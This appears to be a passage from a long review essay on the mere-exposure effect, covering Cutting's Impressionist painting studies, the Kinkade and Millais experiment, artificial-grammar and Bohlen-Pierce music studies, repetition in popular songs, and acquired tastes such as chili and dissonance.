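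The children showed no preference for the pictures that appeared in more books. The age groups largely agreed with one another and seemed to like bright colours, so they weren't choosing at random. Cutting reasoned that if something other than exposure explained the adults' choices, it should have affected the children too. But children may not yet notice what makes a painting good. Cutting's statistics also imply a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, so the children's true figure could be as high as the adults' 59%.

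The children's choices were uncorrelated with the first group of students' choices for the same pairs (r = −.16), although two groups of students tested a year apart had agreed closely (r = .80). This is better evidence that the children differed from adults. Exposure could explain the difference, but so could education or age.

The classroom experiment is more informative because Cutting controlled some of the exposure. At the start of each of 21 lectures on perception, he showed students 12 or 13 of the pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. Over the course, students saw the picture from each pair that was rarer in books four times and the more common one once. At a 22nd class, between 12 and 84 days after seeing the pictures, they chose between the two in each pair.

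These students chose the more common picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the first study. Its share of the choices fell in 41 of the 50 pairs and stayed the same in one. Degas's *L'Absinthe*, for example, appeared 173 times in the books, and its partner, a picture of women outside a café, appeared 89 times. In the first study, 66% of students preferred *L'Absinthe*, compared with 55% of the students who had seen its partner more often in class.

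The paintings were no better or worse than before, so quality alone can't explain the change. Cutting argued that exposure inside and outside the classroom could explain all the results, whereas an account based on quality would need exposure as well. That makes exposure the simpler explanation but doesn't show that quality plays no part. The preference for the common pictures disappeared without clearly reversing. Four showings in class may have made up for years of seeing the common picture elsewhere, or for a real difference in quality.

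Preferences shifted by about nine percentage points for both rarely and commonly reproduced pairs. This doesn't fit Zajonc's logarithmic rule, under which extra showings should matter more for the rarely reproduced ones. Perhaps the students had seen few of either kind before the course.

The design also has weaknesses. Cutting compared different classes two years apart instead of randomly dividing one class, and no class saw the common pictures four times. Students may also have assumed that a lecturer who keeps showing a painting admires it. Nanay similarly argues that exposure to art is rarely "mere", because people usually see paintings in museums and art books, where someone's decision to display them implies that they are good.

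### Kinkade and Millais

Cutting used only pictures by admired painters, so Meskin, Phelan and colleagues tested whether repeated exposure also makes people like bad paintings in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013). Their "good" painter was John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian artist, and their "bad" one was Thomas Kinkade, the American "Painter of Light".

The University of Leeds press release *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?* describes the experiment, which involved more than 100 students. During their classes, one group saw some of the paintings once and others four or five times, while a control group saw none. Both groups then rated how much they liked each painting.

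The students who had already seen the Kinkades liked them less. The result for Millais is less clear. In the press release, co-author Matthew Kieran said that exposure made students like the Millais paintings more. But in their blog post about the experiment, *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013) say only that the fall in liking "was not the case" for Millais. A rise too small to be statistically significant would fit both descriptions.

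If liking for the Millais paintings held steady rather than rose, the experiment found no mere-exposure effect for good art either, which would match the Duke experiments with abstract paintings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetics and Cognitive Science* (2022) reports the rise without this qualification. The fall in liking for the Kinkade paintings is the more reliable result, and is enough to show that people don't come to like every picture they keep seeing.

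Meskin and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that the effect of exposure depends on artistic value. In their view, repeated exposure helps people notice how good or bad a painting is.

### Other explanations for the fall

Cutting objects in *Mere Exposure and Aesthetic Realism* that one bad painter can't represent all bad art. He would want at least two good painters and two bad ones, all from the same period, with similar results for both painters in each pair. Kinkade and Millais worked about a century apart. Hyperallergic's *Bad Art Definitely Bad, Science Confirms* reproduces two of the paintings from the experiment, Millais's *Blow, Blow Thou Winter Wind* (1892) and Kinkade's *A Peaceful Retreat* (2002). Any difference in colour, style or subject between the two painters' work could explain why students reacted differently.

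Boredom is another possibility. If Kinkade's pictures are simpler, the two-factor theory predicts that people will tire of them sooner. But four or five showings are few, and liking for the artworks in Zajonc's 1972 experiment had not begun to fall after that many. Boredom might come faster if Kinkade's pictures resemble one another, because seeing one would then be partly like seeing the others again.

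How much students liked the Kinkades at first could also matter. If they liked the paintings immediately, their liking had more room to drop, while if they disliked them from the start, repetition might have strengthened the dislike. In another 1972 study, Brickman and colleagues found that exposure to abstract paintings could raise or lower liking, depending on whether people's first response was favourable.

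*Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli* (Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran, 2019), a conference poster, also reports that repetition reduced liking, in this case for unpleasant images shown too briefly to be consciously seen. If that result holds up, repetition can make people like an image less even when they have no chance to study its faults. Meskin and colleagues considered this kind of explanation but argued that their paintings weren't "negative" in the usual psychological sense. A sentimental landscape is certainly different from a picture chosen to be unpleasant, but people could still dislike it at first sight.

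The researchers relied on critics to establish that Kinkade's work was bad, including one who had called it "a kitsch crime against aesthetics". Students who shared that opinion, or had picked it up from others, might have reacted to the kind of picture rather than to flaws they noticed by looking. Critics' opinions are a reasonable starting point, but a stronger test would also have independent judges rate the particular paintings.

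The blog post suggests using exposure as a rough test of quality. If people like a picture less after seeing it repeatedly, it is probably bad. Meskin and colleagues applied this test while planning online follow-up experiments. They considered paintings by Armen Eloyan, whose crude style had led a critic to write of "badness", but came to like them more. They decided the paintings couldn't be bad and dropped them.

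That reasoning is circular. If researchers exclude every bad painting that people come to like, they are bound to find that people don't come to like bad paintings. They would have to decide which works are bad before anyone sees how exposure affects people's liking for them.

### Does looking longer reveal quality?

Other experiments give some support to the idea that people benefit from looking at art again, though they don't compare good and bad work. In *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, inexperienced viewers came to like challenging portraits more if they evaluated them repeatedly, but not if they merely became familiar with them. Unexpectedly, people who knew more about art also liked the portraits more after becoming familiar with them, perhaps because they thought about them without being asked to.

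This suggests that people sometimes have to work at a difficult picture before they enjoy it. Rating the same image at every showing tends to lower liking, but that may depend on the picture. Repeated rating may be tedious with an easy picture but help viewers work out a difficult one.

*The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* reports that participants liked artworks they had seen in an earlier session slightly more than new ones, with average ratings of 3.4 and 3.2. In exploratory comparisons by group, people who had received training liked familiar portraits more than new ones, but showed no such preference for abstract works. Neither untrained participants nor experts showed a reliable difference. These comparisons don't show that repetition affects people less as they learn more about art.

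Even if careful looking reveals quality, Cutting's students and Meskin's were probably not looking carefully. Cutting's students saw each picture for about two seconds at a time, which might be long enough to notice a composition or a colour scheme, but not to examine how the artist had handled it.

### Is a canon an accident?

Cutting proposed that exposure helps keep works in the canon, the works a culture regards most highly. Museums and publishers reproduce famous paintings, the public comes to like them, and that popularity encourages museums and publishers to reproduce the paintings again.

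The Caillebotte bequest shows how such a cycle could begin. The French state accepted only part of the collection. The accepted pictures, now in the Musée d'Orsay, appeared in the library books about 50 times each on average, and the rest about 10 times. In the first study, students chose the Orsay pictures over their matched partners 53% of the time, but the rest only 42%. After Cutting accounted for how often the pictures appeared in books, being in the Orsay made no further difference. These results are consistent with officials having chosen the best pictures, but also with their choice having made those pictures famous.

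If exposure rather than quality determines what people admire, one might conclude that there are no facts about which works are better, a view called aesthetic antirealism. Nanay argues that Cutting's experiments can't establish this view because they concern repeated contact with particular paintings. Seeing one Sisley landscape several times may make people like that landscape, but it doesn't explain why they admire Sisley's other work. The argument would apply generally only if exposure to some works also raised liking for new works of the same type.

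There is some evidence that repetition can raise liking for poor work as well as good. *Taste in Art* (Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring, 2017) found that a lecture with images of stained tissue raised ratings of certain abstract paintings.

Nanay also questions whether we can learn much about artistic value from a quick choice. The philosopher Richard Wollheim spent about two hours on average in front of a painting before judging it, and thought first impressions were often misleading. The critic Clement Greenberg was known for judging paintings in a split second. Nanay takes a position between them, holding that first impressions differ from considered judgements but probably have some influence on them.

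Exposure could still weaken one important argument for realism. People broadly agree that some artists are better than others, for example that Mozart is better than Barry Manilow, and realists say the best explanation is that those artists really are better. Nanay replies that people may agree because they grew up with similar works. He suggests that many film critics admire Abbas Kiarostami because his films are composed like the European films they watched in the 1960s. Manilow's fans may have grown up with different music. This alternative explanation doesn't prove that antirealism is true.

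Cutting replied that he is neither a realist nor an antirealist. He accepts that quality probably matters but says he doesn't know how to measure it, so he left it out of his account. He also distinguishes how works enter a canon from how they stay in it. Early purchases, museum bequests, publicity, curators' choices and the attention of art historians all contribute, and he considers mere exposure important but not dominant. This is more cautious than his 2003 paper, in which he rejected the idea that viewers were choosing the better picture.

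Nanay's objection also matters less for this narrower claim. People's liking for the particular painting they keep seeing is enough to explain why one Renoir stays more famous than another.

The philosophers who ran the Kinkade experiment see a more positive role for exposure, in an argument set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Seeing a painting many times doesn't make it good, but it may be a reason to trust one's opinion of it, if repeated viewing makes people more aware of its qualities. Sackris and Larsen, in *The Perniciousness of Higher-Order Evidence on Aesthetic Appreciation*, are more doubtful, arguing that people often can't tell where their pleasure in a work comes from and that the source may have little to do with the work.

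In *Philosophical Aesthetics and Cognitive Science*, a review of these debates, Meskin, Robson and Ichino (2017) don't think the worry is removed by distinguishing liking a painting from judging it to be good, because exposure also affects ratings of goodness. A better reply is that a bias can be real without making most judgements wrong. Cutting's students were choosing between similar works by the same artist, so a small effect could easily change their choice. His experiments don't show that the same effect would make people prefer a clumsy painting to a masterpiece.

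But even if repeated viewing reveals quality, unequal exposure would still distort comparisons. Suppose two paintings are equally good, and people notice more of each one's merits every time they look at it. If a museum puts one on its posters and keeps the other in storage, visitors will believe the first is better. Although it deserves their admiration, they would be wrong to rank it above a painting they had hardly seen.

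## Does liking carry over to new works built on the same formula?

People who have looked at letter strings built on hidden rules tend to like new strings that follow the same rules. In experiments with unfamiliar music, liking has carried over much less. Listeners can learn the pattern a set of melodies shares, but they mainly come to like the particular melodies they have heard many times. Nanay's objection to Cutting depends on whether liking carries over to new works.

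Repetition can mean playing one song many times, using the same chord sequence in many songs, or bringing back a chorus within a song. Distributors, such as radio stations and streaming services, control how often people encounter a finished work. Whoever writes or generates the works decides how much they resemble one another and how much each repeats itself.

A formula is a pattern shared by works that differ on the surface. Psychologists use the term "structural mere exposure" for liking a new item because it follows a pattern met in earlier items. *Implicit structured sequence learning*, a brain-imaging study, distinguishes this from the ordinary mere-exposure effect, which depends on the surface of the items rather than the rules behind them.

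### Liking new strings of letters

Psychologists usually test for structural mere exposure with an artificial grammar, a set of rules for putting letters in order. A small invented one could have four rules:

1. Start with M.
2. Add any number of Ts, or none.
3. Add V.
4. End with X or R.

These rules allow MVX, MTVR and MTTVR. Suppose people look at those three strings without hearing about any rules, then rate two new strings, MTVX and MTXV. Both contain the same four letters, but only MTVX follows the rules. If these people prefer MTVX, and people who never saw the first three strings do not, liking has carried over to a new item.

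In *Implicit Learning and Generalization of the "Mere Exposure" Effect*, Gordon and Holyoak (1983) ran this kind of test with a more complicated grammar and 16 strings of up to seven letters. One group of 46 students memorized the strings and learned that they followed a rule before rating any new ones. Another 36 students only looked at the strings, and rated the new ones before anyone mentioned a rule. A control group of 22 students saw none of the 16 strings. Everyone rated 24 new strings on a scale from 1 to 7. Half of the new strings followed the grammar, and the other half broke it but had similar letters and lengths.

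| What students did first | Average liking, new strings that followed the rules | Average liking, new strings that broke them |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized 16 strings | 4.52 | 4.03 |
| Looked at 16 strings | 4.29 | 3.89 |
| Saw no strings | 3.54 | 3.67 |

The control group slightly but not significantly preferred the strings that broke the rules, so the rule-following strings were no more attractive in themselves. Students who had only looked at the earlier strings rated the new rule-following strings 0.75 points higher than the control group did, and the rule-breaking strings 0.22 points higher. Each group took its test in a single session, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but this wouldn't easily explain why only the exposed students preferred strings that followed the rules.

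The students may have learned familiar letter pairs rather than the rules themselves. In the invented example, every pair of neighbouring letters in MTVX (MT, TV and VX) appears in the strings people had already seen, while MTXV contains two new pairs, TX and XV. People could prefer MTVX just because its parts are familiar. Gordon and Holyoak cite earlier research by Reber and Lewis in which people learned which pairs of letters were allowed, and later where in a string those pairs could appear. Structural mere exposure may therefore be partly the ordinary mere exposure effect, applied to parts of an item. A songwriter who reuses a familiar chord change would benefit whether listeners had learned the rules or only the parts.

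Gordon and Holyoak also tested whether liking depends on how closely a new item matches the pattern. As standards, they used two grids of 100 squares, half blue and half orange in a random arrangement, and they made variants by switching the colour of some squares. Twenty people saw the standards, one standard 40 times and the other 20 times. Another 20 people saw only variants, most of which differed from a standard in fewer than nine squares.

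Everyone then rated the standards and new variants with 5, 10, 25 or 50 squares switched. Liking fell as more squares were switched. People who had seen only variants liked the standards on first sight as much as people who had seen the standards repeatedly. If music worked the same way, a song close to the average of its genre could appeal to listeners on first hearing.

The effect was fragile, however. It disappeared in pilot tests in which people were asked to rate more than ten grids, and an earlier version with only one standard found no effect of exposure. The main experiment had only 40 participants.

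The effect may also depend on how familiar the items' elements are. In 2004, Zizak and Reber ran four artificial-grammar experiments with elements ranging from everyday characters to strange symbols. People learned the grammar in all four. With very familiar characters, they also liked new strings that followed the grammar. With moderately familiar symbols, they liked the strings they had seen before, but not new ones that followed the same rules. With highly unfamiliar symbols, exposure did not increase their liking for either. Liking may therefore carry over to new works more readily when audiences already know the elements a formula combines.

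### A few melodies often, or many melodies less often?

Testing whether people can acquire a taste for a musical pattern is difficult because adults have heard common chord sequences all their lives. The psychologist Psyche Loui and colleagues avoided this problem by composing melodies in the Bohlen–Pierce scale, which Kathios and colleagues later used too. Loui explains in *New Music System Reveals Spectral Contribution to Statistical Learning* that the scale divides a tripling of frequency into 13 equal steps, so a note n steps above the starting note has 3^(n/13) times its frequency. The notes at steps 0, 6 and 10 have frequencies close to the simple ratio 3:5:7, so they can form a chord.

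The melodies also follow a grammar. Four chords come in a fixed order, and at each point the melody can repeat a note, move to another note of the same chord, or go on to the next chord. These rules allow a huge number of melodies, all with the same harmonic pattern.

In two experiments, Loui and David Wessel varied how many different melodies people heard. The total number of plays was almost the same, at 405 in one and 400 in the other. Afterwards, listeners had to pick out melodies they had heard, choose new melodies that followed the grammar, and rate how much they liked various melodies.

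| | 15 melodies, 27 plays each | 10 melodies, 40 plays each |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized the melodies they had heard | Yes | Yes |
| Picked out new melodies that followed the grammar | Yes | No |
| Liked the melodies they had heard more than others | No | Yes |
| Liked new melodies more if they followed the grammar | No | No |

In both experiments, hearing melodies built on a pattern did not make people prefer new ones built on the same pattern. Listeners who heard more melodies learned the pattern, but rated familiar melodies, new melodies that followed it and melodies that broke it about equally. Those who heard fewer came to like the melodies they knew, but didn't recognize the pattern in new ones.

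The difference between 10 and 15 melodies is small, and finding an effect in one experiment but not in another doesn't show that the two results differ reliably. Loui, Wessel and Hudson Kam tested a much larger contrast in a 2010 paper, using sets of five and 400 melodies. Loui (2013) published the experiment files as *Bohlen-Pierce scale artificial grammar learning experiment*. Loui concluded from this research that repetition increases memory and preference, while variety helps people learn the underlying structure.

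Variety probably helps listeners learn a pattern. Someone who keeps hearing five melodies can memorize them note by note, but with hundreds of melodies it's easier to learn what they have in common. In one of Loui's later experiments, students rated how well single notes fitted a melody before and after hearing 400 melodies in half an hour. Their ratings moved closer to how often each note had occurred in the melodies, while the ratings of 24 students who sat quietly for half an hour did not. The experiment tested learning, so it doesn't show whether the students also came to like the music.

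Cui, Collett and colleagues (2016) also found that people can learn a musical pattern without coming to like it more. In *Familiarity and Preference for Pitch Probability Profiles*, they played people sequences in which some notes were more common than others. New sequences with the same mix of notes seemed more familiar than sequences with a different mix, but people didn't like them more.

Kathios and colleagues tried to separate liking for a pattern from liking for a melody. They gave each melody two endings, one that followed the grammar and one that broke it. In the early studies, people repeatedly heard the grammatical versions and then preferred them to the ungrammatical ones. They may have liked either the pattern or the endings they knew.

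In a further study with 163 people, the researchers instead played the versions with ungrammatical endings during the exposure phase. Listeners preferred those versions, so they evidently liked what they had heard more than what followed the rules. But they rated the grammatical versions, which they had never heard, as equally familiar.

Kathios and colleagues concluded that liking depends more on expectations about a particular melody than on expectations about the style. The style may still have had some influence, because the preference for the known ending was about half as large when that ending broke the style's rules (0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.11 in the first study). That difference was not statistically significant (p = .07), so it could be due to chance.

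Structural mere exposure therefore has better support for letters than for music. One reason may be that Bohlen–Pierce notes are like Zizak and Reber's moderately familiar symbols, which people came to like only in the combinations they had already seen. A new pop song uses notes and instruments that its listeners have known since childhood, so liking might spread more easily between pop songs than between melodies in an invented scale. Listeners also have years to learn a real style. In Madison and Schiölde's study, familiarity with a style predicted liking better than the number of plays did, though people also seek out styles they already like.

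### Repetition inside a work

Composers can repeat material within a piece, so that listeners hear it several times even when the piece is unfamiliar. In 2013, Elizabeth Margulis tested the effect of such repetition with eight one-minute excerpts from pieces by Luciano Berio and Elliott Carter, modernist composers whose music often has little obvious repetition. She made altered versions by copying passages and inserting them again, either immediately or later in the excerpt, without trying to make the result artistically convincing.

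Listeners with no experience of this music found the versions with added repetition more enjoyable and more interesting. Margulis questioned them at the end and found they hadn't noticed that they had heard different versions of the same excerpts, or that some versions repeated more than others. Because Margulis compared versions of the same music, differences between the composers or pieces can't explain the result. But a version that repeats a passage also has less variety for its length, so listeners may have liked the lower complexity rather than the repetition itself.

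In *Repetition and Aesthetic Judgment in Post-tonal Music for Large Ensemble and Orchestra*, Touizrar, Knoll and Siedenburg (2021) looked at complete textures instead of single instruments. Post-tonal music isn't organized around a home key. Sixty people listened to excerpts of about three minutes from 14 works, pressed a key whenever something seemed to repeat, and then answered questions about each excerpt, including whether they liked it. Two works were tonal pieces by Grieg and Tchaikovsky, six were modernist works from 1957 to 1968, and six came from after 1970, when many composers returned to more audible repetition.

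Listeners noticed about as much repetition in the post-1970 music as in the tonal music, but they liked the post-1970 music less. In Gérard Grisey's *Partiels*, almost everyone pressed the key at the same moments. Listeners found the excerpt easy to follow but liked it much less than the Grieg and Tchaikovsky. They noticed very few repetitions in Henri Dutilleux's *L'arbre des songes* but liked it moderately well.

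Touizrar and colleagues used a statistical method that condenses many ratings into a few underlying factors. One factor combined liking, interest and having heard the piece before, and another reflected the strength of the repetition. They concluded that the two are partly independent. The method is designed to find separate factors, so the separation alone proves little. It is more informative that liking had almost no connection with repetition strength, because the method could have linked liking to both factors.

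No excerpt combined very weak repetition with high liking, which fits Margulis's result. Some repetition may help people enjoy difficult music but not be enough by itself to make them like it. Touizrar's listeners were also asked to look for repetitions, while Margulis's didn't know that repetition was the subject. The 14 works differed in harmony, instruments and much else, and only two were tonal.

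Repetition inside a work can also change what people gain from hearing it again. Touizrar and colleagues describe an experiment by Tan, Spackman and Peaslee, who played listeners one-minute excerpts of piano music and patchworks made from three unrelated pieces. With repeated hearings, listeners came to like the patchworks more and the intact excerpts less. Perhaps the intact music was already easy to follow, so listeners soon had little left to learn, while the patchworks started to make sense only after several plays.

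In *The Power of Repetition* (2015), Joseph Nunes, Andrea Ordanini and Francesca Valsesia studied repetition in lyrics, both in the laboratory and on the American singles chart, the Billboard Hot 100, from 1958 to 2012. In one experiment, people heard specially produced song excerpts that differed only in their lyrics, and found the more repetitive lyrics easier to process. On the chart, songs with more repetitive lyrics were more likely to reach number one rather than stay near the bottom, and those that reached number one got there faster.

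The experiments give good evidence that repeated words make a song easier to take in. The chart results are weaker evidence that this made the songs successful, because other features could explain their success. Dance songs, for example, may have both repetitive lyrics and a strong beat. A chorus that people learn quickly may also be easier to remember and request without being better liked.

### Do hits sound like other songs?

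In *What Makes Popular Culture Popular?*, Noah Askin and Michael Mauskapf (2017) compared nearly 27,000 songs from the Hot 100, using software that rated musical features such as tempo and danceability. Songs that sounded too much like other recent and current hits were less likely to reach the top of the chart, which suggests that liking may not carry over freely to new songs built on the same formula. The most successful songs tended to differ somewhat from the others, which Askin and Mauskapf call optimal differentiation.

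In *Are Atypical Things More Popular?* (2018), Jonah Berger and Grant Packard used a computer model to identify the topics of thousands of songs' lyrics. They similarly found that songs were more popular if their topics were unusual for their genre. The relationship was weaker in dance music, where lyrics matter less, and in pop. It applied to what the lyrics were about but not to their linguistic style.

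These findings are compatible with the experiments with letters and grids. A country song about an unusual subject may still have the usual chords, instruments and verse structure. Berger and Packard measured only how much a song's subject departed from its genre, so the songs may have followed a formula in most other respects.

Charts also leave out nearly all the songs that failed. This can make unusual songs look more successful than they are. Suppose musicians release 1,000 typical songs and 1,000 unusual ones, with these invented results:

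| | Released | Reached the chart | Reached the top ten | Top-ten share of charting songs | Top-ten share of all songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical songs | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 1% |
| Unusual songs | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 25% | 0.5% |

A songwriter would do better to release a typical song, which has twice an unusual song's chance of a top-ten hit. But a researcher who looked only at songs on the chart would find the unusual ones two and a half times as likely to reach the top ten. Radio stations might play an unusual song only if it is exceptionally good, and the unusual songs on the chart would then be better than the typical ones for reasons other than being unusual.

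Even a complete list of released songs wouldn't show whether exposure to a formula raises liking for new songs that follow it. Record companies promote some songs more than others, and famous artists may have more freedom to experiment. An original hit can also seem typical a year later because others have copied it, so popularity can create a formula as well as result from one. Most importantly, chart data don't record which earlier songs each buyer had heard. To show that exposure has this effect, researchers would have to control what people hear beforehand, as Gordon and Holyoak did with letters.

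### Do audiences tire of a formula?

A listener who tires of one song can switch to another by the same artist. Switching helps much less if the listener has tired of the formula both songs share, because the new song may feel stale on the first play. Taking a break from one song wouldn't help much either if the listener kept hearing others like it.

People encounter a formula far more often than any one work that uses it. Someone who plays 40 songs with the same chord sequence ten times each hears that sequence at least 400 times. In the Deezer logs, listening to a new song peaked at around 10 or 12 exposures. If people tired of chord sequences at a similar rate, they would tire of the common ones before finishing school.

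Listeners may not get bored with old chords in a new song because the melody or lyrics still give them something to learn. Szpunar and colleagues suggest that boredom sets in when there is nothing left to learn. Listeners may also pay little attention to the chords. Touizrar and colleagues cite an experiment in which Taher, Rusch and McAdams played listeners music with two simultaneous melodies. After a motif had repeated only once, listeners' attention could shift from it to new material in the other melody. A changing vocal line might similarly keep people interested in a song while the accompaniment repeats.

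Gordon and Holyoak used grids to run one of the few experimental tests of whether people tire of a pattern itself. They pointed out that, according to Berlyne's theory, people who have seen a pattern enough should prefer a slight variation to the original, and further exposure should make this more likely. Instead, people still liked the unaltered standards best, and their liking fell more steeply with distance from the standard they had seen more often. But they saw only 60 grids for three seconds each, which may not have been enough to bore them, and Gordon and Holyoak did not consider the test complete.

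Cui and colleagues, by contrast, suggested that liking rises and then falls with knowledge, which would explain why people didn't prefer the familiar mix of notes. That is possible, but liking may also never have risen. Distinguishing between these explanations would require ratings after several amounts of exposure, to show whether people first came to like the new sequences and then lost interest.

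Audiences tiring of a formula could also explain Askin and Mauskapf's finding that very typical songs do worse, but so could competition between similar songs for the same listeners and the same places on radio playlists. Ten nearly identical songs could each sell poorly even if the audience enjoyed the formula as much as ever. Similarly, Fechner suggested that whole periods tire of a style and turn to its opposite, but styles can also change because young artists want to stand out or new instruments become available.

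A better experiment would randomly assign people to hear 0, 20, 100 or 400 different songs with the same formula, each only once, over several weeks. Everyone would then rate new songs, some with that formula and some with another. If people tired of the formula, ratings of new songs that used it would eventually fall as the number of songs heard increased, while ratings of the other songs would not. Boredom with a particular song couldn't explain the fall, because nobody would have heard any song twice.

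## How do people come to like what they first disliked?

An acquired taste is a lasting liking for a kind of thing that a person at first disliked or found unrewarding. Young children often come to like a new vegetable after tasting it about ten times, and nearly everyone in some Mexican villages learns to enjoy the burn of chili pepper.

A typical mere-exposure experiment uses items that people have no strong feelings about, lasts about an hour, and measures how much people like those same items. Someone who has acquired a taste for jazz found it unpleasant at first, now enjoys jazz records they are hearing for the first time, and will probably still like jazz next year. They may also have needed effort or guidance, such as a friend who told them what to listen for. Mere exposure can contribute to this change but doesn't explain all of it. Structural mere exposure could help a taste spread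 from a few works to a whole style, though the evidence for it in music is weak.

### How many tastings does it take?

The clearest experiments use food, because researchers can control how often a child tastes something and then watch what the child eats. In 1982 the psychologists Leann Birch and Diane Marlin gave small groups of two-year-olds five unfamiliar cheeses or fruits over about four weeks. The children tasted one food 20 times and the others less often. When they later chose between two of the foods, they tended to pick the one they had tasted more.

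In *What kind of exposure reduces children's food neophobia?*, Birch, McPhee and colleagues (1987) let children aged about two to five look at and smell some new foods without tasting them. The children came to prefer the look of those foods, but they came to prefer the taste only of foods they had tasted.

*Practice does make perfect. A longitudinal look at repeated taste exposure* (2008) cites earlier research which found that 10 to 15 tastings could increase liking for a new food. The children in the 2008 study, a small clinical sample, needed fewer tastings for each new food as their diets grew. Aprifel's *Healthy Eating in Childhood* suggests that infants may need only one. In an experiment by Birch, Gunder and Grimm-Thomas, infants ate about twice as much of a food after a single exposure, up from 35 grams to 72. They also ate more of similar foods, but not of foods from other categories.

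Most of these foods were new to the children rather than disliked. Young children are wary of unfamiliar food, so the tastings may have removed their caution rather than overcome a settled dislike. Most researchers also followed the children only briefly. *Introducing hard to like foods to infants and toddlers*, which Nestlé's nutrition institute published, describes one longer study in which the effects lasted until age six.

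### Tasting, example and calories

*Providing Information about a Flavor to Preschoolers* lists several other ways to get children to like a food. Adults can let them see others eating it, reward them for eating it, mix it with a flavour they already like, or teach them about it. At family meals these happen together, so a child who comes to like spinach may have been influenced by the taste, by seeing an older sister enjoy it, or by the butter on it.

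Experimenters can separate some of these causes. Ahern, Caton and others (2013) repeatedly gave British preschool children a new vegetable, either plain, with a familiar flavour or with extra calories. Repetition alone made the children eat more of the vegetable, and neither addition increased the effect. If children learn to like a food because it fills them up, the extra calories should have helped.

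The effect of social example is harder to separate from the effect of tasting. In 1980 Birch seated preschool children at lunch with classmates who preferred a different vegetable, and within four days many were choosing their classmates' favourite. But children who copy others also taste the food more often, so example may work partly through repeated tasting.

### Chili pepper

Chili is a better test of acquired taste because people dislike its burn from birth. Rozin and Schiller (1980) studied how this dislike reverses in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, using interviews, observations and measurements in Mexico and the United States. They concluded that eating food with gradually increasing amounts of chili seems to be enough to reverse the dislike.

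Rozin and Schiller found that people who like chili still feel the burn, and have come to enjoy the same sensation that puts other people off. Coming to like chili therefore involves a change in how people respond to the burn, not just in how strongly they feel it.

Animals rarely come to like what they first disliked. Improbable Research's *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (2010) quotes Paul Rozin's observation that virtually everyone over five or six in a Mexican village liked chili. The village's animals ate it every day in leftovers, but none of them preferred it. Rozin and two colleagues also tried to get rats to prefer chili, mostly without success. He and Keith Kennel had more success with two chimpanzees that lived among people and came to prefer spicy crackers. The experiment shows that the change can happen in animals, but two chimpanzees are too few to show how often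 it does.

The village animals are evidence against the idea that exposure is enough. They had plenty of exposure, but nobody encouraged them, and they didn't grow up watching their parents enjoy the food. In WNYC's 2015 interview *How Do We Grow To Like The Foods We Once Hated?*, Rozin attributed liking for chili largely to social pressure and teaching. But people differ from dogs and pigs in other ways, including how well they understand that the burn won't harm them.

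Rozin and Schiller suggested that people enjoy chili for the same reason they enjoy roller coasters and very hot baths: the body reacts as if it were in danger, but the person knows it isn't. They called these experiences "constrained risks". On this account, the initial dislike is necessary because the pleasure depends on the body's alarm. They also considered more ordinary explanations, such as that chili improves bland food, has pleasant effects after a meal or brings social rewards.

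### Is the dislike of dissonance learned too?

Western listeners usually find some combinations of notes pleasant, or consonant, and others harsh, or dissonant. Many researchers had assumed this preference was biological. *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception* (McDermott, Schultz and colleagues, 2016) tested this assumption with the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon whose own music has no harmony.

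In the first study, researchers played chords through headphones to people in the United States, in two Bolivian towns and in a village without electricity that visitors could reach only by canoe. The listeners rated how pleasant the chords were on a four-point scale.

| Listeners | People | Preference for consonant chords |
|---|---|---|
| American musicians | 23 | Strong |
| American non-musicians | 25 | Strong, but weaker than the musicians' |
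| Residents of La Paz, the capital | 24 | Modest |
| Residents of San Borja, a small town | 26 | Modest |
| Tsimane' villagers | 64 | None |

The Tsimane' understood the task and could express preferences, since they rated laughter above gasps and smooth tones above rough ones, as the other groups did. The researchers repeated the study with 50 other Tsimane' listeners and added harmonies made from recordings of Tsimane' songs. These listeners preferred some songs to others but were again indifferent to whether the harmony was consonant.

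The Tsimane' could hear the difference. In another test, the researchers put some of the frequencies in a tone slightly out of tune, so that one sound seemed to split into two. Tsimane' listeners noticed this less reliably than American musicians but much better than chance, and even the most accurate of them did not prefer consonance. McPherson, Dolan and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations*, later found that the Tsimane', like Westerners, tend to hear the notes of consonant intervals as a single sound. People can therefore perceive consonance in similar ways without liking it equally.

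The groups differed in more than the music they had heard, and people were not randomly assigned to a culture. But the preference was stronger where people had more contact with Western music, and McPherson et al. (2025) cite evidence that it also grows between childhood and adulthood. These results make it much more plausible that the preference is learned than that it is fixed. Western listeners who come to like dissonant music may therefore be overcoming a learned dislike rather than an inborn one.

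### Atonal music

Dissonance is only one of the difficulties of atonal music. *Atonal Music* used software to compare 50 excerpts of tonal piano music with 50 atonal ones. The software scored how clearly each excerpt suggested a key. Tonal excerpts averaged 0.8 and atonal ones 0.5, about the same as white noise. The atonal excerpts also had a less regular pulse. The researchers had chosen music with these features, so the scores describe the difficulty but don't prove that all modern music has it.

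Listeners can still form some expectations. In one experiment the researchers cite, people who had heard a series of twelve different notes expected none of them to come back. A computer model trained on artificial pieces in a similar style also predicted works by Schoenberg and Webern better than one trained on tonal music, so there are patterns for listeners to learn.

*Atonal Music* suggests that when most guesses fail, a correct one may be especially rewarding because it shows listeners that they are beginning to understand the style. The setting may also matter, because a concert hall or a programme note leads people to treat strange sounds as art and tolerate more confusion than they would elsewhere. To test this, the paper proposes giving some listeners information about a piece beforehand and seeing whether it raises liking more for atonal than for tonal music. The paper's analysis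 of excerpts did not test these hypotheses about pleasure.

Repetition can help people like difficult music, but some listeners evidently need something more, or never acquire the taste. McDermott (2012), in *Auditory Preferences and Aesthetics*, cites experiments in which Americans came to like modern classical music and Pakistani music more after a few hearings. But Chmiel and Schubert's listeners still disliked the two most unusual pieces after ten hearings.

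### Music from one's youth

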